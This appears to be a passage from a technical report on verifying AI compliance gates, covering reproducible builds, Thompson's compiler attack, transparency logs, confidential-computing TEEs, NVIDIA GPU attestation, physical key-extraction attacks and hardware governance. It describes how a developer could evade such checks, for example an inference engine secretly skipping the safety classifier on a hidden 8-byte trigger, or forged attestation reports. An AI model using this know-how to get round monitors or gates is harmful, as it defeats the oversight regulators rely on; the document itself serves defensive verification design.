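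The strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary. Ordinary builds often differ slightly because the tools insert the date or a folder name, or process files in a varying order. Once engineers have removed these differences, even one outsider who gets a different result has found evidence of tampering or error. The source doesn't have to be public, since a regulator could rebuild the software in a secure room from source that the developer shows to nobody else.

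Meta hasn't reached this point. After the audit, it began building its binaries from version-controlled source or checking them against recorded hashes, but Hess and colleagues rate the issue as only partially resolved. Outside reviewers still can't be sure that the source they read matches what the machines run.

If a build isn't reproducible, the verifier can rely on whoever carried it out. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades the evidence in three steps:

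- **Level 1:** the binary comes with a provenance record, which states the source and the build process.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- **Level 3:** the service also keeps builds from influencing one another, and keeps the signing key away from the people who write the build instructions.

Level 3 protects well against a rogue engineer but does little against a dishonest company that runs the build service, because the company controls the key and can sign a false record. Hess and colleagues recommend that two engineers from independent teams approve each new hash before publication. In a developer-run gate, one of those engineers would have to work for someone other than the developer.

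Even a reproducible build depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler with two hidden tricks. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both tricks to the new version. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source code, and they will still pass from each version of the compiler to the next. A verifier who rebuilds the login program with this compiler gets the same binary as the attacker, including the secret password, so the match doesn't show that the program is safe. In a gate, the attacker could target the scoring program instead of the login program.

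David Wheeler worked out a reply, diverse double-compiling, and gave a full account of it in his 2009 dissertation. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler of different origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code differs from the suspect binary's, because a different tool produced it, but it should behave as the source specifies.
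2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

The two files are identical if the suspect compiler matches its source, since programs with the same behaviour then produced both from the same source, and they differ if the suspect compiler added something that isn't in its source. The second compiler can be slow or have bugs, as long as the bugs don't affect this job and it doesn't contain the same hidden tricks. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a widely used open-source compiler. A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source.

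The method has limited use for AI software at present. Compilers for NVIDIA's GPUs are partly closed-source, so outsiders don't have all the source code the method requires. For a large language model, part of the compiler therefore stays in the trusted computing base.

### Logs that expose a secret version

A reproducible build lets outsiders check a release they have, but it doesn't reveal whether the developer built another version for a single server. A transparency log addresses this if the verifier's software refuses to connect to any machine whose measurement isn't in the log. The developer then has to publish a secret version's hash in order to run it.

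Most such logs use a Merkle tree. Each entry has a hash, each pair of hashes goes into a further hash, and so on up to a single root:

parent = H(left child ‖ right child)

Changing any entry changes the root hash of the log's tree. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. A similarly short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, so a verifier that has saved yesterday's root can detect a deletion.

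WhatsApp's log is weaker. The internet company Cloudflare keeps it as a series of signed, timestamped periods, and Meta acknowledges that it isn't a Merkle tree. Hess and colleagues note that nothing links one period to the next. Cloudflare could give one researcher a certain hash for a period and later give somebody else a different one, and the two would have to compare every period to find out. The consultants suggested including the previous period's hash in each new one:

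Dₓ₊₁ = SHA256(Dₓ, Tₓ₊₁)

Here D is the log's hash at the end of a period, T is the new entry and SHA256 is a standard hash function. Two people who agree on the latest value then agree on the whole history. Meta hadn't made the change by the end of the review, arguing that two separate companies would have to collude to cheat. That is a fair answer to a regulator checking one company but a poor one to a foreign government, because a single state may have power over both companies. Even with the periods linked, an operator can keep two complete logs and show them to different people, so observers have to compare what they receive.

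The software that consults a log has to check which log an entry comes from and how old the entry is. At first, WhatsApp's software accepted entries from any of Meta's logs at Cloudflare, including test logs that nobody monitored, so an engineer could have registered a malicious version in a test log. It also accepted entries of any age, so once researchers had found a flaw in an old version and Meta had fixed it, an insider could have put the old version back into service. The software now accepts entries only from a fixed list of logs, and entries for virtual machine images expire after three weeks. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

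All of this only makes a bad version discoverable. The consultants judged the service by a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code as long as somebody is likely to find it eventually. The prospect of discovery may deter a company from reading its customers' messages, but it offers less protection when one wrong verdict can do lasting harm. If a release gate approves a dangerous model and the developer publishes the weights, finding the altered scoring program three months later won't undo the release. For such a gate, someone should inspect the software before its hash goes on the list of approved versions.

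### What outsiders can inspect at Apple and Meta

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, shows how much inspection a company can allow without publishing all its source code. A device sends its request only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. In a 2024 statement reproduced in a ComputerBase post, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, including the operating system and the applications.

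Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* presents a detailed security guide and a Virtual Research Environment, a set of tools for examining the software. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can use the tools to inspect each release, check that the log is consistent, start a release in a virtual machine on their own Mac, and modify and debug it. They can therefore confirm that a published image matches its log entry, and can do negative testing without asking Apple's permission.

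Apple has released source code for only some components, so researchers can't rebuild the whole image from source. They have to reverse-engineer the other components from machine code, which is slow and may not reveal a small deliberate change like the 4-byte comparison. A virtual machine on a Mac can't show them whether the servers in Apple's data centres have genuine, unopened chips. Apple designs the chips and writes both the server software and the phone software that checks the log. If a developer's gate had a similar design, the verifier should use its own checking program.

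Meta's approach differs in who can see what. It makes its binaries available to "eligible researchers", sometimes with a delay of up to about 90 days if a version contains another company's unannounced security fix. It keeps models and system prompts private, and only contracted reviewers may examine them, under confidentiality agreements. For a messaging service, the code that handles the messages is the main concern, so the division makes some sense. (It isn't watertight. Hess and colleagues suggest that insiders could train a model to give unusually long answers to messages containing certain words, and then spot those answers by the size of the encrypted traffic.)

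For the example gate, the division would let outsiders read the code that passes each request to the safety classifier, but not the classifier or its instructions, which determine the verdict. Meta's log offers a useful precedent because it has a separate series of entries for the thresholds used in integrity checks, so outsiders can at least tell when a threshold file changes. If the threshold were published, anyone could also check that it matches the rule.

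### Less code to inspect

*Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) covers serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs short programs on demand. It reports how many thousands of lines of code users have to trust in several kinds of system.

| System | Host kernel and hypervisor | Firmware | Guest kernel | Runtime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine | 2,872 | 903 | 3,177 | 744 | 7,696 |
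| Confidential virtual machine | – | 903 | 3,177 | 744 | 4,824 |
| Library operating system (Gramine) | 1,115 | 903 | – | 36 | 2,054 |
| Their own design (Hacher) | – | 332 | – | 780 | 1,112 |

The second row has 2.9 million fewer lines of trusted software than the first. The host's kernel and hypervisor are still there, but the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so they can't read it. Users therefore rely more heavily on the chip, whose design the table doesn't count.

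The remaining 4.8 million lines are mostly the guest's Linux kernel. One way to reduce them is to build a minimal image with only what the job needs. Meta's guest system has a kernel, the program that produces attestations, a narrow channel for network traffic and some software for collecting metrics. Its engineers removed the ordinary network interfaces, and the only extra kernel modules are the GPU drivers. These limits give an attacker fewer ways in, but the kernel is still too large for anyone to read completely.

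A library operating system shrinks the attested software further by removing the separate guest kernel. It puts the few operating system functions that one program uses in a library inside that program. Gramine, one such system, has only 36,000 lines of its own code. But some programs need functions that the library doesn't have.

Hacher keeps a full Linux system for convenience but removes it from the trusted computing base. AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels. Hacher puts a small monitor at the highest level and Linux at a lower one. Each user's program runs in an isolated area with a small library operating system. Linux carries encrypted requests and results in and out of these areas, and it can lose them but can't read or change them. This applies the old principle of separating privileged from unprivileged code. When a program had to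 start from scratch, the whole request took 85 to 93 per cent less time than on a confidential virtual machine.

Small code is also feasible to verify by mathematical proof. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does little more than divide up memory, share out processor time and pass messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification states, using software that checks each step of the proof. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The proof has about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years.

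The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) extended it to the compiled binary, so it no longer relies on the compiler being correct, which removes Thompson's problem for this one program. The proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing, and it can't show that the specification is what a regulator would want.

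At the same rate, proving the 3.2 million lines of the guest kernel in the table would take over 7,000 person-years. Proof tools have improved since 2009, but Linux also changes every week. The realistic use of a verified kernel in a gate is to isolate the components from each other. It could guarantee that the developer's inference engine can't write to the scoring program's memory, even if the engine contains bugs or malicious code.

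### Moving the inference library out

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to the inference code. The system runs on a microcontroller, a small, cheap processor of the kind found in sensors. Its hardware has a secure area, which holds the keys, and a normal area for everything else. The usual way to get a trustworthy result is to put the whole inference program in the secure area, which takes 34,865 lines of code in the paper's comparison. Nearly all of that is a library of neural network functions, and a bug in the library could expose the keys.

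VECODI leaves the library in the normal area and protects it from there:

1. The secure code hashes the inference program and the model, compares the result with a stored value, and locks the memory they occupy.
2. When a request arrives, the secure code checks its signature, turns off interrupts so that nothing else can run, and starts the inference program.
3. The program reads the sensor, runs the model and returns a result.
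4. The secure code locks the memory again and signs a record of the program, the model, the input settings and the result.

The secure code has 1,523 lines, about 4 per cent of the original. It is the same for every model and library, so experts could examine it once and reuse it. The protection adds 0.83 milliseconds to a 1,161-millisecond run. Signing the record takes another 230 milliseconds, but the usual design would also have to sign its results.

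For some claims, the library is outside the trusted computing base. The verifier can learn which program ran on which model without trusting the library, because the library can't reach the signing key and can't change after the check. But the library is still in the base for the result itself, since a miscalculation would produce a wrong score with a valid signature. Kiri and colleagues say that if the inference program has a flaw, their system can guarantee only that the secure area stays safe, not that the result is correct.

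They also assume that the model's provider is honest and writes a correct inference program, so if the developer ran the gate, the verifier would have to approve the program first. The approach hasn't been shown to work for large models. The test model occupied 76 kilobytes, and a machine that serves thousands of customers can't turn off interrupts for each of them.

### Why line counts mislead

Sabanic and colleagues count about half as much trusted code for their design, Hacher, as for the library operating system Gramine, but they include the host's kernel only for Gramine. Gramine can also run inside a TEE that excludes the host's kernel, and without those 1.1 million lines its total would be 939,000, which is less than Hacher's. The runtime counts probably don't cover the same components either, since they are 36,000 lines for Gramine and 780,000 for Hacher. Kata, a system of lightweight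 virtual machines, totals 13.6 million lines, nearly twice the figure for an ordinary virtual machine, because the count for its runtime alone is 8 million.

The count of 1,523 lines for VECODI covers four operations of the secure code. It omits the operation that installs the program and its keys, as well as the secure start-up and storage that the design assumes. The trusted computing base still shrank greatly, but these omissions make the figure a poor basis for comparison with other systems.

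Lines of code also differ in how much harm they can do. A driver for a device that the machine doesn't have may add thousands of lines that never run, while a single setting defeated WhatsApp's attestation. The consultants used a compiled table of 176 bytes to write into protected memory. A safety classifier's eight billion weights add nothing to the line count, though the classifier may be the part of the gate most likely to fail. It is more useful to ask which inputs the developer controls, which code reads them, and what that code could do if it went wrong.

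### Code that the verifier may not read

A developer may refuse to show its inference code, because a faster engine is worth a lot of money. Testing the engine from outside will find ordinary faults but can miss a deliberate trick. Suppose the engine also runs the classifier of condition (b), and skips it whenever a request contains a certain secret 8-byte value. A tester who tried a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

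Separating the engine from the check can reduce the amount of software that must be trusted. Suppose a small public program sends every response from the developer's secret engine to a classifier that runs on a separate open-source engine. If the secret engine has no keys and no other route to the customer, it is outside the trusted computing base for condition (b), because the classifier sees whatever it returns. It remains inside for condition (a), because it can lower the score by answering badly. For that condition, the developer could run the test on an approved open engine, which may be slower but is needed only once. The verifier would then need evidence that the model behaves the same on the engine that serves customers, such as a comparison of sample answers from both engines.

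Developers may also have less need for secret engines than they claim. Meta used vLLM, an open-source engine, to rebuild the part of its service that runs the language model, partly so that it could publish more of the code. Anyone can read vLLM's code, but there is a lot of it and few people will read it all.

The remaining option is a confidential review, like the one Trail of Bits carried out. That review found serious flaws that outsiders would have struggled to find, and Meta fixed most of them. But the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, and the time is limited. Hess and colleagues had 12 engineer-weeks, and they warn that their list of findings is not complete. They also didn't fully analyse the software that ran the language model, the part a reviewer of a compliance gate would most need to understand.

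A review also goes out of date. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, while the audit took four weeks. Because Meta publishes the base system and the applications as separate packages, a reviewer can concentrate on what has changed. A regulator could require such a review before any new hash goes on the approved list. But this would delay urgent fixes, because a version with a dangerous flaw would stay in service until the reviewer finished checking its replacement.

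## Hardware, firmware and keys on the developer's own machines

A reviewer who has read every line of a gate's software still has to rely on the processor that runs it, which contains software of its own. Microcode, an updatable layer inside the chip, determines how the chip carries out instructions. Many server chips also have a security processor, a small separate computer that measures virtual machines and signs attestation reports. A GPU has several small processors, each with its own firmware. A back door in any of these could change a score in memory and still report the measurement of the approved software, so they all belong in the trusted computing base.

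Researchers often find flaws at this level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. Vendors can fix many of these with updates. But the first code a chip runs is usually in read-only memory, which stops the developer from tampering with it but also makes any bug in it permanent.

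### Whoever holds the key can sign anything

A verifier accepts an attestation report after checking its signature, the certificates behind the signing key and the measurement, but these checks don't directly establish what the machine ran. On a genuine chip, the firmware fills in the measurement of whatever it loaded. However, anyone with the signing key can write the approved measurement into a report and sign it on a laptop, and that report will pass the same checks.

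Someone who extracts the key from one chip can sign false reports in that chip's name until the vendor revokes its certificate. Someone who controls a certifying key can generate new signing keys and certify that they belong to genuine chips, even though no such chips exist. Revocation won't help much in this second case, because nobody knows which certificates to revoke.

The security of AMD's confidential virtual machines depends heavily on AMD itself. Eisoldt and colleagues describe two kinds of signing key for these machines. One is derived from secrets inside an individual chip. The other is derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each enrolled cloud provider, so that the provider can move virtual machines between servers. An intermediate AMD key certifies both kinds, and AMD's self-signed root key, which AMD keeps private, certifies the intermediate key.

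For a compliance gate, the verifier should require the chip-specific key. The other kind of key identifies the cloud provider rather than the processor, so the verifier can't tie the report to an inspected machine. Both kinds depend on the firmware version, which prevents a developer from passing off old, vulnerable firmware as current.

A vendor has strong commercial reasons not to certify false keys. Those reasons may be enough for a regulator checking a company, but not for a government whose rival can give the vendor orders.

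### What outsiders can verify in the main clouds

Eisoldt and colleagues examined the confidential virtual machines that Microsoft, Amazon and Google offered in early 2025. They asked which parts a customer could verify and which they had to trust.

| Service | Report from the hardware | Virtual firmware | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, AMD | A copy saved at start-up | Closed | Measured, but by Microsoft's closed software |
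| Azure containers, AMD | Direct | Closed | Closed |
| Amazon AWS, AMD | Direct | Open; customers can reproduce the measurement | Not measured |
| Google Cloud, AMD | Direct | Closed | Not measured |
| Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Direct | Closed | Measured, but by Google's closed firmware |

Where the firmware is closed, customers can at most compare its measurement with a value that the cloud provider supplies. A match shows that the machine loaded what the provider intended, which is poor evidence if the provider is the suspect. Customers of Azure's virtual machines also got a saved copy of the hardware report, so they couldn't have their own random number included in it to prove that it was fresh.

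Amazon did best on firmware, but a closed Amazon tool modifies the customer's operating system image before launch, and the customer can't export the result. So even if something measured the operating system, the customer couldn't calculate the correct value.

Eisoldt and colleagues left out Amazon's Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the operator. The attested audit by Schnabl and colleagues and the attested guardrail by Jin and colleagues both ran on Nitro. Nitro is a reasonable choice if Amazon has no stake in the result, but Amazon couldn't credibly use it to attest a gate on one of its own models.

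The paper suggests several reasons for these gaps. Governments can compel cloud providers to hand over data, somebody has to supply the firmware, and many customers regard the provider as neutral and use confidential computing to protect themselves from other customers.

A developer with its own data centre could close most of the gaps, because it chooses the firmware. A verifier could require open firmware with a reproducible build. It could also require measured direct boot, which places hashes of the operating system's kernel, initial file system and start-up arguments inside the firmware image so that the launch measurement covers them. The evidence about software could be better in the developer's data centre than in a public cloud, even though the hardware is more exposed.

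### NVIDIA's closed firmware

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This feature extends the protected area of a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to include the GPU. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers, but the GPU's firmware is closed, and so is most of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU.

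In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how the H100's system operates by adding logging to the open drivers, intercepting calls from the closed software and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some questions remained open. For example, an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which of the GPU's small processors carries out attestation.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key it uses to sign its reports. A report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA also runs the online service that the verifier uses to check whether a certificate has been revoked. One company therefore makes the chip, writes the firmware, certifies the key and decides which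 measurements are correct. Outsiders can verify that a GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA approved, but they have to accept NVIDIA's account of what the firmware does.

Gu and colleagues also tested the barrier between the GPU and the host machine, which the developer owns in a developer-run gate. In confidential mode, a firewall should hide most of the GPU's control registers, the settings through which a host normally manages it. The researchers read the whole register area of an H100, about 4.2 million locations. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether a host could use any of them to interfere with a computation.

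Data and commands travel between the CPU and the GPU through memory that the host can read and change. The system encrypts the commands but leaves some surrounding information unprotected, including the pointers that show which command comes next. Gu and colleagues conclude that a host could alter these pointers to reorder, repeat or omit commands, which might partly undermine correct execution. A company that only wants to keep its data private might tolerate this, but a gate also needs the computation to be correct. Gu and colleagues don't demonstrate a changed model output. They also couldn't determine how well the system protects CUDA's own traffic, which includes the model's weights, because CUDA is closed source.

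Outside researchers would be more likely to find such flaws if NVIDIA paid for reports of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quoted the company in 2025 as saying it "does not currently have a bug bounty program".

### Protecting several GPUs at once

Many large models need more than one GPU. The first software releases for the H100 allowed a confidential virtual machine to use only one, and the eight-GPU server that Gu and colleagues tested still had this limit. Later releases added a mode for several H100s. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves traffic between the GPUs, over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, unencrypted to avoid slowing it down. Anyone who can tap those connections might be able to read or alter the data.

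NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs and two Intel processors. They ran each job with and without protection on the same GPUs and disks. The protected runs used a TDX virtual machine and the GPUs' confidential mode.

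| Job | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34 to 39% |
| One GPU, modified serving software | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| Eight GPUs, training with 16-bit numbers | 13% |

The training figure is the increase in time per step, and the other figures are losses of throughput. The two single-GPU rows are for different models. The multi-GPU serving rows are for MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, handling 32 simultaneous requests. Most of Asad and Grunseid's figures come from single runs and may be off by about two percentage points, but they repeated the two long-answer measurements several times.

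The large penalty in the first row comes from the software. Serving programs normally copy each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Moving the copying to a separate thread removes nearly all the delay.

Encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 per cent, a loss that software changes can't remove. This mainly slows the stage in which the model processes the prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data. That stage is a smaller share of the total work when the answer is longer.

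A safety classifier has the least favourable pattern, because it may read thousands of tokens and write a one-word verdict. But a classifier with eight billion weights fits on one GPU, so there is no NVLink traffic to encrypt. With modified software, the developer could probably run condition (b)'s classifier in a TEE only slightly slower than outside one. For condition (a), even the 14 per cent penalty would not matter. So the developer can no longer argue convincingly that GPU protection is too slow for an attested gate.

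Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, assumed that an attacker couldn't break the protection and measured only its effect on performance. They didn't time attestation or the start-up of confidential virtual machines. Their results cover a single server, while leading developers train models on thousands of GPUs in many servers. Confidential mode blocks the usual fast transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPUs, and the paper doesn't measure that slowdown.

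Vendors are working on a connection that should eventually let a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, without copying everything through memory that the host controls. In February 2026, Linux 6.19 added initial support for encrypting the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU and authenticating the devices on it. Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system in June 2026.

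### The owner can open the machine

In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated machines (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *Poster: TEE.fail*). A verifier could therefore receive a report with a valid signature, current firmware and the approved measurement, even though the approved software never ran. An ordinary company could afford this attack, whereas some other physical attacks would take the resources of a state.

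According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD both consider such attacks out of scope for their products. In a notice about two earlier physical attacks from the same year, Intel says that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access, and that it doesn't plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws). Intel advises anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well it is physically protected.

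Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that TEEs are supposed to protect against physical access. Vendors have promoted TEEs as a way to avoid trusting the operator, and a cloud operator has physical access to its servers. But the vendors' position is workable for many cloud customers, because a large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and it usually gains nothing by forging the result of a customer's computation.

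A developer that owns its data centre employs the guards, decides where the cameras point and may gain a great deal from forging a passing result. The verifier of a developer-run gate therefore has to consider physical attacks, which the vendors exclude from their threat model.

Some responses to these attacks depend on knowing where a machine is. Intel notes that owners can identify which platforms they control during attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects now check that a machine is in a secure cloud, or accept only processors known to be in safe places. For a developer-run gate, such a check would only confirm what the verifier already knows, that the machine is in the developer's building. The check becomes useful once someone other than the developer guards the machine, because the verifier can then refuse reports from any other processor.

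Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with new microcode, and they expect physical attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Guards and seals

If the chip can't resist tampering by its owner, people can restrict the owner's physical access to it. A release gate may need only a few servers, so the developer could put them in a locked room that nobody can enter without a representative of the verifier. Cameras would record everyone who opened a cabinet, and the verifier would keep a copy of the recordings. Repairs would need the same supervision, because a technician replacing a faulty part could install a modified one.

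A runtime gate is much harder to guard, because it may run on every server that answers customers. The developer can guard fewer machines by using them only for the classifier and the code that enforces its verdicts. But the developer could then send some answers to customers by another route, so guarding these machines doesn't prove that every answer passes through the gate.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Tamper evidence is a more realistic goal than hardware no one can break into, and a developer that expects to be harmed if it is caught may decide not to cheat.

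How well the seals protect a gate depends on when the inspector checks them. For a release gate, the inspector can check the seals just before and just after the test, and accept the verdict only if they are intact both times. For a runtime gate with monthly inspections, a broken seal casts doubt on up to a month of verdicts, and some of the harm from wrong verdicts may be irreversible. The seals also have to be in place before the developer first has the machine to itself. Otherwise, the developer could extract the key before the machine is sealed, and the machine might later pass every inspection while someone used the copied key elsewhere.

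### Open designs and a separate guarantee processor

Open-source chip designs can reduce dependence on one vendor's secrets by letting outsiders read circuits and firmware that they must currently take on trust. OpenTitan is an open design for a root-of-trust chip, which stores a machine's keys and verifies its software at startup. Caliptra, whose founders include AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open design for a similar component that chip makers can build into a larger processor.

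But reading the design doesn't show what the factory made. Unlike a reproducible software build, a finished chip has no hash that outsiders can calculate and compare. Inspectors have to take chips apart, which destroys them, so they can examine only a sample.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 chips and inspectors destroy 50 at random. If 50 of the 1,000 have been altered, the inspectors have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one has been altered, the chance is 5 per cent, and one may be enough to defeat a release gate. The developer must therefore not choose which of the remaining chips runs the test. The inspectors may also fail to recognise an altered chip they have picked.

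The verifier could ask for a separate processor dedicated to enforcing the rules, instead of relying on the security features of an ordinary AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a design, called FlexHEG. A guarantee processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it can verify how the chip is used and, if configured to, block uses that break the rules. Depending on the agreement, either the chip's owner or a group of states could change the rules. The proposal requires the device to be fully open source and able to withstand tampering by a state.

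For a release gate, a guarantee processor could hold the verifier's public key and block the AI chip from running weights that lack a valid approval. Even if the developer replaced the loader on its servers, it couldn't run unapproved weights on those chips, but it could run them on older chips that have no guarantee processor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares FlexHEG with an earlier proposal to spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the AI chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no enclosure would protect them. FlexHEG's single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but an attacker would only have to defeat that one processor. It would also have to examine all the data entering and leaving the AI chip, and nobody has published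 measurements of how much this would slow the chip down.

Neither design is ready. The assessment cites a finding that on-chip governance mechanisms have no working prototypes and an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a practical reason to keep verification hardware off the AI chip. If the same chip runs the model and checks it, better security may require delaying or redesigning the whole product, which chip companies have little commercial reason to do. A separate device can be designed for security alone and replaced without replacing the AI chips, but the verifier then has to make sure that the developer can't route work around it.

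### Requiring several vendors to agree

A verifier that can't fully trust any vendor might ask three of them to check the same result. Suppose each vendor has a 10 per cent chance of failing, whether through a flaw, a stolen key or a secret agreement with the developer, and that the failures are independent. If a pass requires all three to agree, a forgery needs all three to fail:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

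However, each vendor's device has to process the model's weights and the secret test questions. If a failed device can leak them, a single failure is enough. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271

The table also shows how often failed vendors could block a pass that the developer deserved.

| Rule | Forged pass possible | Deserved pass blocked | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
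| One vendor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| All three must agree | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Requiring all three devices to agree makes a forgery 100 times less likely, which benefits the verifier. It also makes a leak nearly three times as likely, so the developer has a legitimate reason to object. The two-of-three rule makes blocked passes much rarer but doesn't make leaks less likely. To prevent leaks, the devices would have to run where they can send out only the verdict.

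The vendors are probably less independent than assumed, since they may buy components from the same supplier or have their chips made in the same factory. If each vendor still has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but 2 percentage points of that come from a flaw shared by all three, the probability of a forgery rises from 0.001 to about 0.02. Adding a fourth vendor with the same flaw would hardly reduce it. Choosing vendors with different designs and factories, under different governments, would be better.

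Using more than one vendor doesn't automatically provide this protection. A confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU involves two vendors, but they do different jobs and neither checks the other. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the data before the GPU receives it. If a failure of either vendor is enough to forge a pass, the probability that a pass can be forged is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, nearly twice the 0.1 for one vendor.

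### Whether rival states can share a trusted chip

Some researchers think that two rival states will never be able to trust the same processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single method of verifying a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker can hide malicious circuits in a component design bought from another company, change the chemical treatment of the silicon without adding any circuits, or swap the silicon inside the package. An update can't repair any of these once the chip is in use. The paper therefore proposes a system in which each side relies only on its own processors and checks the other's output.

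Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host fears that the device will leak, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. A developer and a verifier have much the same fears about a compliance gate.

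The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, and Britain and Norway later developed one together. None has entered routine use under a treaty. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), by Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II. The processor's makers are very unlikely to have planned a back door for warhead inspections decades later. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

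This record is a reason not to depend on a shared AI chip, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible, because politics also held back nuclear verification and a warhead's secrets may be more sensitive than a language model's.

The best argument for auditable hardware is that the shared part can be a separate guarantee processor instead of the AI chip. This processor could be much simpler, and both states could study its design, watch its manufacture and take random samples apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* accepts that transparent designs and supply chains could create some mutual trust and would be a useful extra layer, although its own system doesn't depend on them.

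A simple chip isn't enough, however, because testing a model requires running it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that open-source processors such as OpenTitan are far slower than modern AI hardware. A jointly trusted data centre would need assurance about every company in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, its manufacturer TSMC and the memory suppliers. According to the paper, this could take years of collaboration, but several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips themselves are insecure.

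The case for auditable hardware is much stronger when a regulator is checking a company than when two rival states are checking each other. A company probably can't alter a chip inside another firm's factory, so an open design, random samples and supervised delivery would remove most of its opportunities to cheat. A state can't assume that its rival is unable to alter chips at the factory. If the estimates for on-chip mechanisms are right, the two states would also have to wait five and a half to eight years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Any earlier agreement would have to work with hardware that at least one side distrusts.

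## Replacing trusted machines with recomputation and proofs

Two parties who distrust each other's hardware can still agree on an answer that is easier to check than to produce. Nobody can find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number with today's computers, but anyone given the factors can multiply them and compare the product with the original number. A machine that supplied the factors could be faulty or hostile and still would not belong in the trusted computing base, because anyone could detect wrong factors by multiplying them.

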